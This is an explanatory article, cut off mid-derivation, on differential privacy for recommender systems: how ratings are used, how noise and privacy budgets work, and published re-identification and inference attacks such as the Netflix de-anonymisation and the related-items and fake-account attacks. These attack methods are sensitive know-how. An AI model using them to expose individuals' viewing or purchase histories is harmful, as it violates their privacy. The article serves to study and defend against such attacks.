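# Differential privacy in recommender systems: what user histories reveal, how noise protects them, and what it costs in accuracy

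## How recommenders use personal histories, and what differential privacy is

A recommender system is software that picks the few songs, films or products a user is likely to want from a large catalogue. Most learn from the combined interaction data of all their users, meaning records of who played, clicked, bought or rated which item, so one person's recommendations depend partly on what other people did. Differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation. Engineers meet the definition by adding random noise of a calculated size, and a number called the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), measures how strict the limit is.

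A published value of ε means little on its own, because the same value may describe protection for one song or a whole listening history, and that protection may be against the public, other users, or the company that runs the service. Knowing how a recommender uses a history helps explain why these differences matter.

### From a table of ratings to a recommendation

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides recommenders into two broad families. Content filtering uses descriptions of the items. For example, the internet radio service Pandora had trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering uses only patterns in many users' past behaviour. It is usually more accurate than content filtering, but it has no past behaviour to use when a user or an item is new.

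Suppose a music service has five users and six artists, and users rate artists from one to five stars. A dash marks an artist the user has not rated.

| | ABBA | Björk | Coltrane | Drake | Enya | Fela Kuti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 2 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Ben | – | 4 | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | – | – | 4 | 4 | – |
| Dev | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Ema | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | 5 | 1 |

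Should the service show Ana Fela Kuti? The neighbourhood method looks for artists whose ratings rise and fall together. Ben, Dev and Ema gave Fela Kuti 5, 3 and 1 stars and gave Coltrane 4, 3 and 2. The two sets of ratings move in step, and their Pearson correlation, a common measure of similarity, is exactly 1. Björk's 4, 2 and 3 follow Fela Kuti's ratings only loosely, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard item-to-item prediction, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky set it out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, is an average of the user's own ratings of the most similar items, weighted by similarity. Ana gave Coltrane 5 and Björk 2, so her predicted rating for Fela Kuti is

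(1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) / (1 + 0.5) = 4 stars.

Fela Kuti is the only artist she hasn't rated who correlates positively with any artist she has rated, so he goes to the top of her list.

This small table shows how Ana's recommendations can reveal something about whether Ben is in the data, though three shared raters would be far too few in practice. If we delete Ben's row and repeat the calculation, only Dev and Ema remain as shared raters. They put Björk and Fela Kuti in opposite orders, so the correlation between the two artists turns negative, Björk drops out of the average, and Ana's prediction rises from 4 stars to 5.

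Koren and Bell recount in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that neighbourhood methods dominated the field before matrix factorisation became a first choice. Matrix factorisation describes each user and item by a vector, typically of 20 to 100 numbers called factors. The predicted rating is the inner product of the user's and the item's vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Nobody decides in advance what a factor stands for. When Koren and colleagues factorised the ratings of the film service Netflix, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. A user's value for this factor is therefore a hint about their age and gender.

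A procedure called stochastic gradient descent finds the vectors by trial and correction. It starts with arbitrary values, say (1, 1) for Ana and (1, 2) for Coltrane. Their inner product is 3, but Ana gave Coltrane 5, so the error is 2. The algorithm then adds to each vector the other vector multiplied by the error and a small step size. With a step of 0.1, Ana's vector becomes (1.2, 1.4) and Coltrane's becomes (1.2, 2.2), which raises the prediction to 4.52. The algorithm loops through all 18 ratings many times, with a penalty on long vectors to keep the model from fitting the few known ratings too closely. Practical versions first account for how each film and each user differ from the average. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above the average and Joe tends to rate 0.3 below it, then the starting estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9, and the vectors only have to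 account for the rest. Only Ben, Dev and Ema rated Fela Kuti, so only their ratings shaped his vector directly. Once training ends, the system can still multiply his vector by Ana's to predict how she would rate him.

Many services have no star ratings, so they rely on implicit feedback, which is preference inferred from behaviour such as plays, clicks or purchases. Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender from viewing records, explain why such data need different handling. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. A purchase may be a gift, and a television may be playing to someone asleep. A high viewing count is also weaker evidence of liking than a high rating, since people watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week.

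Their solution splits each record into a preference and a confidence. Preference is 1 if the user watched the show and 0 otherwise. Confidence is 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched the show through, and α = 40 worked well in their tests. Two full viewings thus give a preference of 1 with a confidence of 81, and no viewing gives a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1. The model then fits every cell of the table, including the blanks (30 cells in the example above, compared with 18 ratings), so the shows a user did not watch also become training data. It recommends the items with the largest inner products.

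### Measuring accuracy

To test a recommender, researchers hide part of each user's history, run the system on the rest and compare its output with the hidden part. For ratings, they mostly report one of two error measures, both in stars. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If the true ratings are 4, 2 and 5 and the predictions are 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 0, 1 and 2 stars, so the MAE is 1 and the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29.

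Squared error suits numerical scores, as Hu and colleagues note, but implicit feedback needs a different measure, usually a score for a ranked list. Recall at k is the share of a user's hidden items that appear among the first k recommendations. NDCG at k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of their positions. A hit in position p counts for 1/log₂(p + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The sum over all hits is then divided by the highest sum possible. Suppose a researcher hides two artists, and the top three recommendations include one of them, in second place. Recall at 3 is 0.5, and NDCG at 3 is 0.63/1.63, or about 0.39. If the hit were in first place, recall would still be 0.5, but NDCG would be 0.61. Higher values are better for both ranking scores, whereas lower values are better for the two error measures.

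### The definition of differential privacy

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, like the table above with and without Ben's row. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the procedure's own random draws, since the data are fixed. D and D′ may differ by a single interaction or by everything one user did, and this choice changes what ε means. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. No output can then be more than e^ε times as likely with Ben as without him or, because D and D′ can swap places, less than 1/e^ε times as likely. The item-to-item prediction fails this test for every finite ε because Ana's score is always 4 with Ben in the table and never 4 without him. Any procedure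 without randomness fails in the same way if its output depends on the data.

Papers differ in how they define neighbouring datasets. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) distinguishes an "unbounded" definition, in which one dataset has an extra record, from a "bounded" definition, in which one record replaces another. Replacing Ben with somebody else is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure that satisfies ε = 1 under the unbounded definition may satisfy only ε = 2 under the bounded one.

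An observer who has every row of the table except Ben's may want to know whether his is there too. Before the release, the observer has some estimate of the odds, which are the probability that Ben's row is in the table divided by the probability that it isn't. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the output can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A belief of 50% can end between | A belief of 10% can rise to |
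|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% and 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% and 99.3% | 94% |

The limit on how much the observer's odds can rise grows exponentially with ε. At ε = 0.1 the observer learns almost nothing about Ben, and at ε = 1 the observer may form a decent guess. At ε = 5 the guarantee allows near certainty, and the privacy blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, uses the jump from 10% to 94% to warn against budgets of that size. Pathiraja and Reiter observe that the literature recommends ε below 1, that practitioners use larger values, and that there is no standard way to choose. They propose that the data holder first decide how much a person's participation may raise an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive, then find the ε that keeps within those limits. The data holder might perhaps allow the odds to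 double for an adversary who starts out neutral, and to rise by more for one whose initial odds are very low.

The bound covers only what Ben's own record adds. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study that finds that smoking causes lung cancer. An observer who knows that a man smokes will then think he is at higher risk, whether or not he took part in the study. Likewise, if the data show that people who like Coltrane tend to like Fela Kuti, anyone who knows that Ben likes Coltrane can reasonably guess that he likes Kuti too. No choice of ε is meant to prevent that inference.

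### Adding noise to a count

Suppose the service wants to publish how many people listened to a certain artist last month, and the true answer is 1,000. The engineer first works out the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between two neighbouring datasets. If the unit of privacy is a user, adding or removing one user changes the number of listeners by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Total plays would be a worse statistic to release because one fan can account for thousands of them, so the engineer would first have to cap how many plays each user contributes.

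The next step is to draw a random number from the Laplace distribution and add it to the count. The distribution's density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b is the scale, so it peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. If the true count changes by 1, the distribution of the noisy count shifts by 1, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(1/b). Setting b to the sensitivity divided by ε makes that maximum factor e^ε, the limit set by pure differential privacy.

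With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1. The published count is off by one listener on average and is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10 listeners, and the published count is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 30 is only 3% for this artist but more than twice the true count for an artist with a dozen listeners.

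The observer knows of 999 listeners and gives even odds that Ben is the thousandth. At ε = 1, the service publishes 1,001.3, which is 2.72 times as likely if the true count is 1,000 as if it is 999, so the observer's belief that Ben is a listener rises from 50% to 73%. If the service had published 999.5, the belief would have stayed at 50%, because that figure is halfway between the two possible counts. If it had published 997, the belief would have fallen to 27%, even though Ben is a listener.

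The tails of Gaussian noise, the bell curve, drop so fast that, far enough out, an output can be any number of times more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. No finite ε covers every case, so a second parameter, δ, allows for the exceptions. In *The privacy loss random variable*, Ted works through a count with Gaussian noise of variance 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The likelihood ratio exceeds the limit of e^ε, here 3, about 5.4% of the time, usually by a little. Weighting each of these cases by how far it exceeds the limit gives the true δ, about 0.011.

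Kazan and colleagues show that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is not the same as pure differential privacy holding with probability 1 − δ, although people often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. They derive a usable substitute for that description. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, an observer who starts out 50% sure will end up between 48% and 52% sure with at least 99% probability. To give meaningful protection, δ must be far smaller than one over the number of users, because a procedure that picks one user at random and publishes that person's entire history satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to that fraction.

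Engineers accept δ because Gaussian noise can be smaller than Laplace noise when one person affects many numbers at once, as listeners do. Suppose the service publishes a count for every artist and caps each user at 200 artists. One user can then change up to 200 counts by 1 each. Laplace noise must scale with the sum of those changes, 200, and Gaussian noise with their Euclidean length, the square root of 200, or about 14. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard formulas give each count a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 566 listeners with Laplace noise and 150 with Gaussian. For a single count, Laplace noise is smaller.

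All of these calculations assume that the software implements the mathematics correctly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists common pitfalls in putting the framework into practice, which it calls privacy hazards.

### Repeated releases and later processing

Privacy budgets add up across releases, a property called composition. If a service publishes two results about the same people, each with ε = 0.1 and independent noise, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the pair has ε = 0.2. A year of weekly counts at ε = 0.1 each has a total ε of 5.2, beyond the bottom row of the table of odds above. Protection weakens because an observer can average the 52 counts. If the audience has not changed, averaging shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from about 14 to about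 2.

Simple addition overstates the total privacy loss from many releases, and finer theorems give lower totals if a small δ is allowed. Kazan and colleagues compare them for releases with ε = 0.05 each and an observer who starts at 50%. By simple addition, the ceiling on the observer's belief passes 80% after 28 releases; with the tightest theorem, it takes 96 releases. They also consider an organisation that publishes daily statistics about a stable set of subscribers, with a daily budget that looks small (0.01 in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related measure). The ceiling is 83% after one week and 96% after one month, and it passes 99% after 58 days. These ceilings assume an observer with implausibly complete knowledge, and Kazan and colleagues point out that with particular kinds of noise the observer's belief stays below them. Still, a daily budget is very incomplete information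 without the number of days, and companies retrain recommenders again and again on much the same people.

A second useful property of differential privacy is called post-processing. Once a result is differentially private, nothing done to it afterwards can weaken the guarantee, provided no one goes back to the original data. The service can round its noisy counts, replace negative ones with zero, sort them into a chart or compute similarities from them, all without increasing ε. But the condition is hard for recommenders to meet. A system that combines noisy similarities with Ana's exact ratings has gone back to the original data, at least for Ana.

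Noise can also be added to things other than published counts. *Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 papers and sorted them by whether they add noise to the user data, to the updates during training or to the finished model. Randomised response adds noise to the data by having a device sometimes report a random answer instead of the true one. DP-SGD, a noisy form of the gradient descent described above, adds it to the training updates. The vast majority of the papers tested their methods on film ratings, which are less sensitive than some other personal data.

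### Why encryption does not do the same job

Müllner and colleagues list two other techniques that developers use to protect users of recommenders. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with scrambled data that it cannot read. Federated learning keeps each history on the user's own device, which sends only model updates to the server. Both restrict who sees the raw data during the computation, but neither changes the result. Even under perfect encryption, Ana's prediction would have been 4 with Ben in the data and 5 without him, and anyone able to see her screen could still reason backwards from it. The review cites work showing that neighbourhood recommendations can expose the histories of the neighbours behind them, and a study in which researchers inferred users' age and gender in a federated recommender. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals, but if a central server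 adds the noise, that server still holds every true history. Some designs therefore combine the techniques, using encryption or local storage to keep histories from the company and noise to protect them from anyone who sees the output.

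## What listening, viewing and buying histories give away

Besides recommendations, a user's history can leak through the datasets companies publish for research, the playlists users publish, and the lists of related items services show to every visitor. Researchers have used all of these to learn about individual people.

The attacks differ in what the attacker starts with. In re-identification, the attacker has a collection of unnamed histories, knows a few facts about one person, and looks for that person's history. In attribute inference, the attacker knows whose playlists or recommendations they are and tries to predict a trait such as age or gender. In transaction inference, the attacker has no individual histories and watches public lists change to work out what one person has just played or bought.

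### Finding one person among records without names

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 dated ratings from 480,189 subscribers over six years, with a number in place of each subscriber's name. Netflix said on the contest website that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't identify their own records reliably, because it had released only a sample of the data and had altered some of it.

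Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that removing names from Netflix's ratings data did not make its subscribers anonymous. Their attack relies on the data being sparse. The catalogue had 17,770 films and the average subscriber had rated about 200 of them, so two subscribers' lists seldom overlapped much. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of films both subscribers had rated by the number either had rated. For most subscribers, this figure did not exceed 0.5 with anyone else in the dataset, even when the stars and dates were ignored. Subscribers didn't need unusual tastes to be distinctive, since about 80% had rated at least ten films outside the 500 most rated.

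Knowing a few films that a subscriber has rated quickly narrows the search for that person. As a rough calculation, a film that 5,000 subscribers have rated cuts the field from 480,189 people to 5,000, or about 1%. If tastes were independent, a second film of this kind would leave about 50 people, and a third would leave the target and perhaps one other. Real tastes overlap, so each new film helps less than that, but the star ratings and dates narrow the field further. Several facts that each fit many people can together identify one person. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts, each splitting the remaining candidates in half, are enough to single out one person in the world. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), looking back on the work in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, described the general principle as at least 60 years old.

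The attacker starts with a short list of films the target has seen, with star ratings and approximate dates. A program compares the list with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score. Each film adds more to the score if the ratings and dates are close and if few subscribers rated it. A film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

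The attacker could single out 99% of records with eight films, two of them possibly wrong, and dates up to 14 days off. Two films with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, about 3 bits of uncertainty remained, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Without any dates, the attacker could single out 84% of subscribers by getting six films out of eight right, as long as the films were outside the 500 most rated. These tests simulated the attacker's knowledge by taking data from the published records and adding errors. Since Netflix had released the records of only about one subscriber in eight, Narayanan and Shmatikov also deleted the target's record and ran the program again to see whether it would pick the wrong person. With high probability, it correctly reported that the target was missing.

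Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the attack with real outside knowledge, using the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The sample was small because the site's terms restrict automated collection. Two users had very strong matches in the Netflix data, with the best record 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up in one case and 15 in the other. For nearly all the others, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that the test can't be used to estimate what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. In one of the matched records, they drew conclusions about the subscriber's politics from ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky, and guessed at religious views from ratings of two films about Jesus. These conclusions are much less certain than the match, since a rating may reflect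 the film's quality more than the viewer's beliefs.

People who rate films publicly on IMDb choose which ones to mention, but matching their profile to their Netflix record exposes the other films they rated on Netflix. Once that record is linked to their name, they also risk being recognized if they discuss those films under a new pseudonym.

Netflix's alterations did little to prevent this. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the true histories of two acquaintances who were in the dataset, and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have made matching harder, but would also have damaged the correlations between films, which contestants needed.

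When the contest ended in 2009, Netflix announced a second one and planned to release data including renters' ages, genders, ZIP codes and past choices. That December, four subscribers filed a class action over the first dataset, accusing the company of breaking the Video Privacy Protection Act, a US law that covers rental records. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also had privacy concerns. Netflix cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010 and settled the lawsuit a week later.

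By 2019 researchers had re-identified people in location data, credit card records and browsing histories, among other kinds of data. In their retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that attacks only improve with time, so a database's protection should rest on a provable guarantee, not on the absence of a published attack. They also think companies should have to show that nobody can link their anonymised data to individuals, instead of leaving critics to show that somebody can.

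### Hiding the names of the items as well

Netflix removed the subscribers' names but left the film titles. Removing the titles too may protect people less than it seems to if the data include text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers are meaningless to a human reader. Many recommenders use embeddings of plot summaries or book descriptions to represent items, and companies often share these embeddings with outside service providers.

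Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested whether an attacker could tell which item each leaked embedding stood for. The attacker has the same language model as the company and a public catalogue of titles or descriptions. With these, the attacker computes an embedding for every catalogue entry and ranks the entries by similarity to the leaked one. Beková and Alves score the attack by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct item's position. The score is 1 if the correct item is always first and 0.5 if it is always second.

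For 1,000 films whose embeddings came from plot summaries alone, an attacker who had only the titles scored between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the language model. A random ordering would score less than 0.01. Scores for books were lower, between 0.45 and 0.69. With 5,000 films, the scores fell only to between 0.69 and 0.88.

Identifying films from their embeddings threatens privacy when the embeddings come with a table of users' ratings, because the attacker can then look for a person as in the Netflix attack. The attacker starts with a few films the target rated and the number of stars the target gave each one. For each user in the table, a program takes each known film and finds the most similar embedding among the items that user gave the same number of stars. It adds up these similarities, and the user with the highest total is the best match. Beková and Alves found that a small number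 of ratings was often enough to identify the right user in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

As a defence, Beková and Alves had a language model rewrite the plot summaries without titles, names of people or names of franchises. The title-only attacker's score for 1,000 films dropped to between 0.12 and 0.17. But an attacker who had separately written descriptions of the films still scored 0.43 to 0.51 and could re-identify users effectively, and the rewritten summaries made the recommender's predictions worse. The attacker has to know which language model the company uses, but in early tests Beková and Alves could recognise the right one among several candidates. Differential privacy for users would not change these embeddings, because plot summaries contain no user data, and could protect only the ratings that go with them.

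### Predicting traits from playlists

Sometimes no matching is needed because the user's name is already on the data. In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 15 traits of 739 Spotify users from their public playlists, about 14 per user. The traits included age, gender, country, smoking, drinking and the five personality scores that psychologists commonly use.

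To train a model, the attacker needs people with public playlists whose traits are known from social networks or surveys. The attacker converts each playlist into 111 numbers describing features such as genres, tempo, release years and artist popularity. The most successful model connects any two playlists that share a song, mixes each playlist's numbers with those of the playlists connected to it, and combines all of a user's playlists into one prediction. The attacker can then apply the trained model to anyone with public playlists.

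Cecconello and colleagues measure success by macro-F1 rather than the share of correct predictions. The F1 for each possible answer is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people given that answer for whom it is right) and recall (the share of people for whom it is right who were given it). Macro-F1 is the average over all the answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones. If 72% of users are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 72% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.42 because its F1 for women is zero.

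The table gives macro-F1 for five of the traits and the average across the ten on which Cecconello and colleagues tested their defence. The defence adds dummy playlists to the user's public profile.

| Trait | Random classifier | Attack | Attack with 1 dummy playlist | Attack with 4 dummy playlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Marital status | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
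| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Average of ten traits | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The playlists evidently contain information about their owners, but the first column probably makes the attack look stronger than it is. The random classifier's scores hardly varied between rounds of testing, which suggests that it always gave the same answer. A coin toss would score close to 0.5 on a trait with two possible values, and the score of 0.60 for marital status is not far above that. The new models also beat five simpler classifiers on only 9 of the 15 traits. For openness, one of the personality scores, the best simple classifier reached 0.35 and the new models no more than 0.25. An attacker who relied on such a prediction about a particular person would often be wrong.

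In the defence, the platform picks other people's real playlists to serve as dummies, choosing those that cause the most errors in the attacker's model, and then adjusts their numbers to cause more. One dummy playlist lowers the average score by 0.10, and three more lower it by only another 0.02. These figures depend on the defender knowing the attacker's model. Cecconello and colleagues did not test an attacker who expected dummy playlists and trained a new model on profiles that contain them.

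They also tried adding random noise to the measures that Spotify computes from the sound, such as danceability and tempo. The noise was as large as the natural variation in each measure, yet the attack worked almost as well as before, probably because the genres, artists and release years were unchanged. Noise has to cover everything that depends on the user's choices, including these.

### Predicting traits from recommendations

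Recommendations also depend on a user's history, so a list of them may reveal the user's traits even if the history stays private. People post such lists on social media and in forums. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied what an attacker could predict about a user from 20 recommendations, depending on what else the attacker had.

The weakest attacker is an outsider who sees the target's recommendation list and has a training group of users whose lists and traits are known. The strongest also has other users' interaction records. This attacker runs three common types of recommender on those records and keeps the one whose lists best match the real service's. In the tests, the best match was matrix factorisation, which reproduced about 62% of the real top 20. The attacker uses its item vectors, together with embeddings of the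 titles, to extend the target's list from 20 items to 50. A classifier then learns how much weight to give each item when predicting the trait.

Zhang and Liu report accuracy, the share of correct predictions, so the natural baseline is a program that always gives the most common answer. The table shows both for MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The baseline figures come from the dataset's user file, and the others are the highest accuracy each attacker reached.

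| Trait | Always the most common answer | Outsider with lists only | Attacker who also has other users' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72% (men) | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| Age (7 groups) | 35% (25 to 34) | 35.0% | 46.5% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% (students) | 12.8% | 21.4% |

On all three traits, the outsider guessed about as well as someone who had never seen the lists. The strongest attacker did better, but got only four or five more correct answers per hundred users for gender, compared with about 12 more for age.

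Accuracy alone slightly understates what the lists contain. The outsider also reached an F1 score of 0.64 for gender. Zhang and Liu don't say how they averaged it, but if it is macro-F1, always answering "man" would score 0.42. In that case, the outsider's program must have recognised a fair number of women, though it also misclassified some men. So the lists do carry a signal about gender, but it is too weak to make the program more accurate overall than always answering "man".

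Zhang and Liu repeated the attack on FairMI, a recommender designed to remove private information from its user and item vectors. The strongest attacker's accuracy for gender fell from 76.4% to 73.9%, and they take the small drop as a sign that their attack is robust. But FairMI removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over the same 72% baseline.

Both this attack and the playlist attack predict people's traits from their tastes, using links that hold across many people. Whether differential privacy is supposed to prevent such predictions is a separate question.

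### Watching related-items lists change

Many services show a list of related items next to each item, like Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". Such a list combines the behaviour of thousands or millions of people and names none of them. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* (2011) that anyone who records how the lists change can sometimes work out what a particular person did. In a Princeton CITP blog post of the same name explaining the paper, Calandrino gives the example of a Mozart fan who plays a Justin Bieber song, which slightly raises the service's estimate of how similar the two artists are.

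Mozart and Bieber have so many listeners that one person's listening would not visibly change their related-items lists. But suppose Ema has written online about three obscure acts, a Faroese choir, a Bolivian noise duo and an Ethiopian organist, each with 25 listeners on the service. An attacker saves the related-items lists of all three every day. One evening Ema plays an album for people recovering from alcoholism that 99 others have played. The next day the album appears in all three lists. If it had appeared only in the choir's list, any of the choir's 25 listeners could have caused the change. But probably only Ema listens to all three acts, so the attacker concludes that she played the album and knows roughly when.

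One person's listening changes the similarity between obscure items far more than between popular ones. Many services measure similarity by the cosine, which is the number of people who played both items divided by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. Ema's evening raises the similarity between the album and the choir from 0 to 1/√(25 × 100), or 0.02, which may be enough to put one in the lower part of a long list of items similar to the other. If two stars have a million listeners each, 200,000 of them shared, a fan of one who tries the other raises their similarity only from 0.2 to 0.2000009.

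The attacker's program counts how many of the known items' lists a new item has appeared or risen in, and infers a transaction if the count passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer but more accurate inferences. The program ignores bestsellers among the known items or gives them less weight, because their lists change for many reasons. The attacker can learn the known items from product reviews, playlists embedded in blogs, or conversation.

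The attack detects the effect of something Ema did, whereas a recommender predicts what she might like. The attack therefore fails if she isn't in the data and works best if nobody there resembles her. This makes it closely related to membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a given user or interaction was in the training data.

Calandrino and colleagues tested versions of the attack on four real services and a simulated one.

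| Service | What the attacker watched | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch (personalised advice) | Covariances between answers to personal questions | 15 of each volunteer's 20 answers | A third of the hidden answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing (book catalogues) | Related-books lists | 200 books for each of 3 users | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
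| Last.fm (music) | Related-tracks lists | The 500 most-played tracks of each of 9 users | For one user, 557 correct out of 2,612, or 7 out of 10 |
| Amazon | Related-products lists and sales ranks | Products that customers had reviewed | A few inferences supported by later reviews; accuracy unknown |
| Simulation with Netflix data | Related-films lists with similarity scores | A random half of each history | 4.5% of active users' transactions at 90% accuracy |

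The experiments on real services were small. The first test on Hunch had five volunteers with five hidden answers each, so a third of the 25 hidden answers is about eight. The volunteers also answered questions the researchers had chosen. In a second test on Hunch, with eight simulated users, the attack got 59 of 80 hidden answers right, while a statistical predictor using the same published data got 27. The difference must come from the attack's use of changes in the data over time.

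The researchers had no Amazon purchase records, so they could check the program's inferences only by waiting for customers to review the inferred products. In one case, a film with a gay theme entered the lists of five products that a customer had reviewed, all within a day. At about the same time, its sales rank improved from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. The customer reviewed the film within a month. That customer was evidently willing to disclose the purchase, but the method would work equally well on a purchase that somebody wanted to keep private.

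The simulation gives the most reliable figures because Calandrino and colleagues had every true transaction. They built a recommender much like Amazon's, ran it on 10,000 users from the Netflix Prize dataset, and tried to infer one month's ratings for the roughly 1,570 users who had at least 100 public ratings. These users made about 1,510 ratings that month, so 4.5% of them is about 68. When the program made as many inferences as there were ratings, only 22% were correct. With all 460,000 users in the system, dozens of people would have rated most pairs of popular films on the same day, and the researchers expected accurate inference to be difficult. Users of a large service are generally safer, but a large catalogue reduces this protection because it spreads the users more thinly over the items.

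People with unusual tastes face more risk than the 4.5% success rate suggests, for two reasons. First, when the attacker knows that someone likes a rare item, few other people could have caused a change in that item's list, just as a rare film narrowed the search in the Netflix attack. Second, when someone tries a rare item, it moves further in the lists than a popular one would. In the simulation, the program was more likely to infer obscure films than popular ones, and an ordinary predictor would have ranked more than half of the films it inferred below 1,000th for that user. People whose interests cross several genres are also at higher risk, because few others share the combination.

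Less accurate inferences can also do harm. A person can deny an inference that is only 50% likely to be right, but the denial won't help much if an insurer or employer acts on suspicion.

An attacker who opens fake accounts may not need to wait for changes. Some recommenders find the users most similar to a given user, say the 20 nearest, and suggest what those users have bought. Calandrino and colleagues describe an attack on such systems in which the attacker opens 20 accounts and fills each with the same eight or so items that the target is known to have bought. The 20 nearest neighbours of each fake account are then very likely to be the other 19 fakes and the target. Anything the service then recommends to a fake account, other than the shared items, must come from the target's history.

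Services can make these attacks harder by shortening the lists, since a single purchase has most effect near the bottom, or by updating the lists for unpopular items only a few times a year. Slow updates helped protect Last.fm's users. The service normally refreshed its lists about once a month, but did so only once in the first four months of the experiment, so each user's plays were mixed with those of millions of others. Last.fm also tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks. But such measures also keep new and obscure items away from people who might like them, and none guarantees a limit on what a cleverer attacker could learn.

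Differential privacy would provide such a limit. If the unit of privacy were a user's whole history, the limit would hold for Ema as much as for a fan of Mozart. But these services publish a list for every item and keep updating it, which would soon use up a small privacy budget. Enough noise to hide one of 25 listeners would also hide much of the real similarity between obscure artists. In a 2011 reply to a reader of the Princeton CITP post, Calandrino wrote that he knew of no differentially private method that could handle the size and update frequency of real recommender systems and still give good results.

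## What the guarantee covers when the output is personal

A related-items list is the same for every visitor, but a personal recommendation should reflect one user's history. If a guarantee kept that history from having any effect on the user's own list, the list would be useless as a personal recommendation. To judge a claim such as "private recommendations with ε = 1", a reader needs to know how much of a person's data ε covers, who may see the output, and what an observer could still infer.

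### One interaction or a whole history

An interaction-level guarantee defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one record, such as Ben's rating of Fela Kuti, while a user-level guarantee lets them differ in everything Ben has done on the service. The interaction-level guarantee needs much less noise. Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta (2017), in *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited*, point out that most earlier private methods for filling in a table of ratings could guarantee meaningful accuracy only at the interaction level.

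An interaction-level guarantee still limits what an observer can learn about a whole history, but the limit may be very loose. Take a listener who has played 116 artists, and a procedure M with ε = 0.1 per interaction and δ = 0. Now delete the listener's interactions one by one. This produces a chain of datasets from D₀, which has the full history, to D₁₁₆, which has none of it, and each dataset is a neighbour of the next. Every deletion can change the probability of a set of outputs S by a factor of at most e^0.1, so

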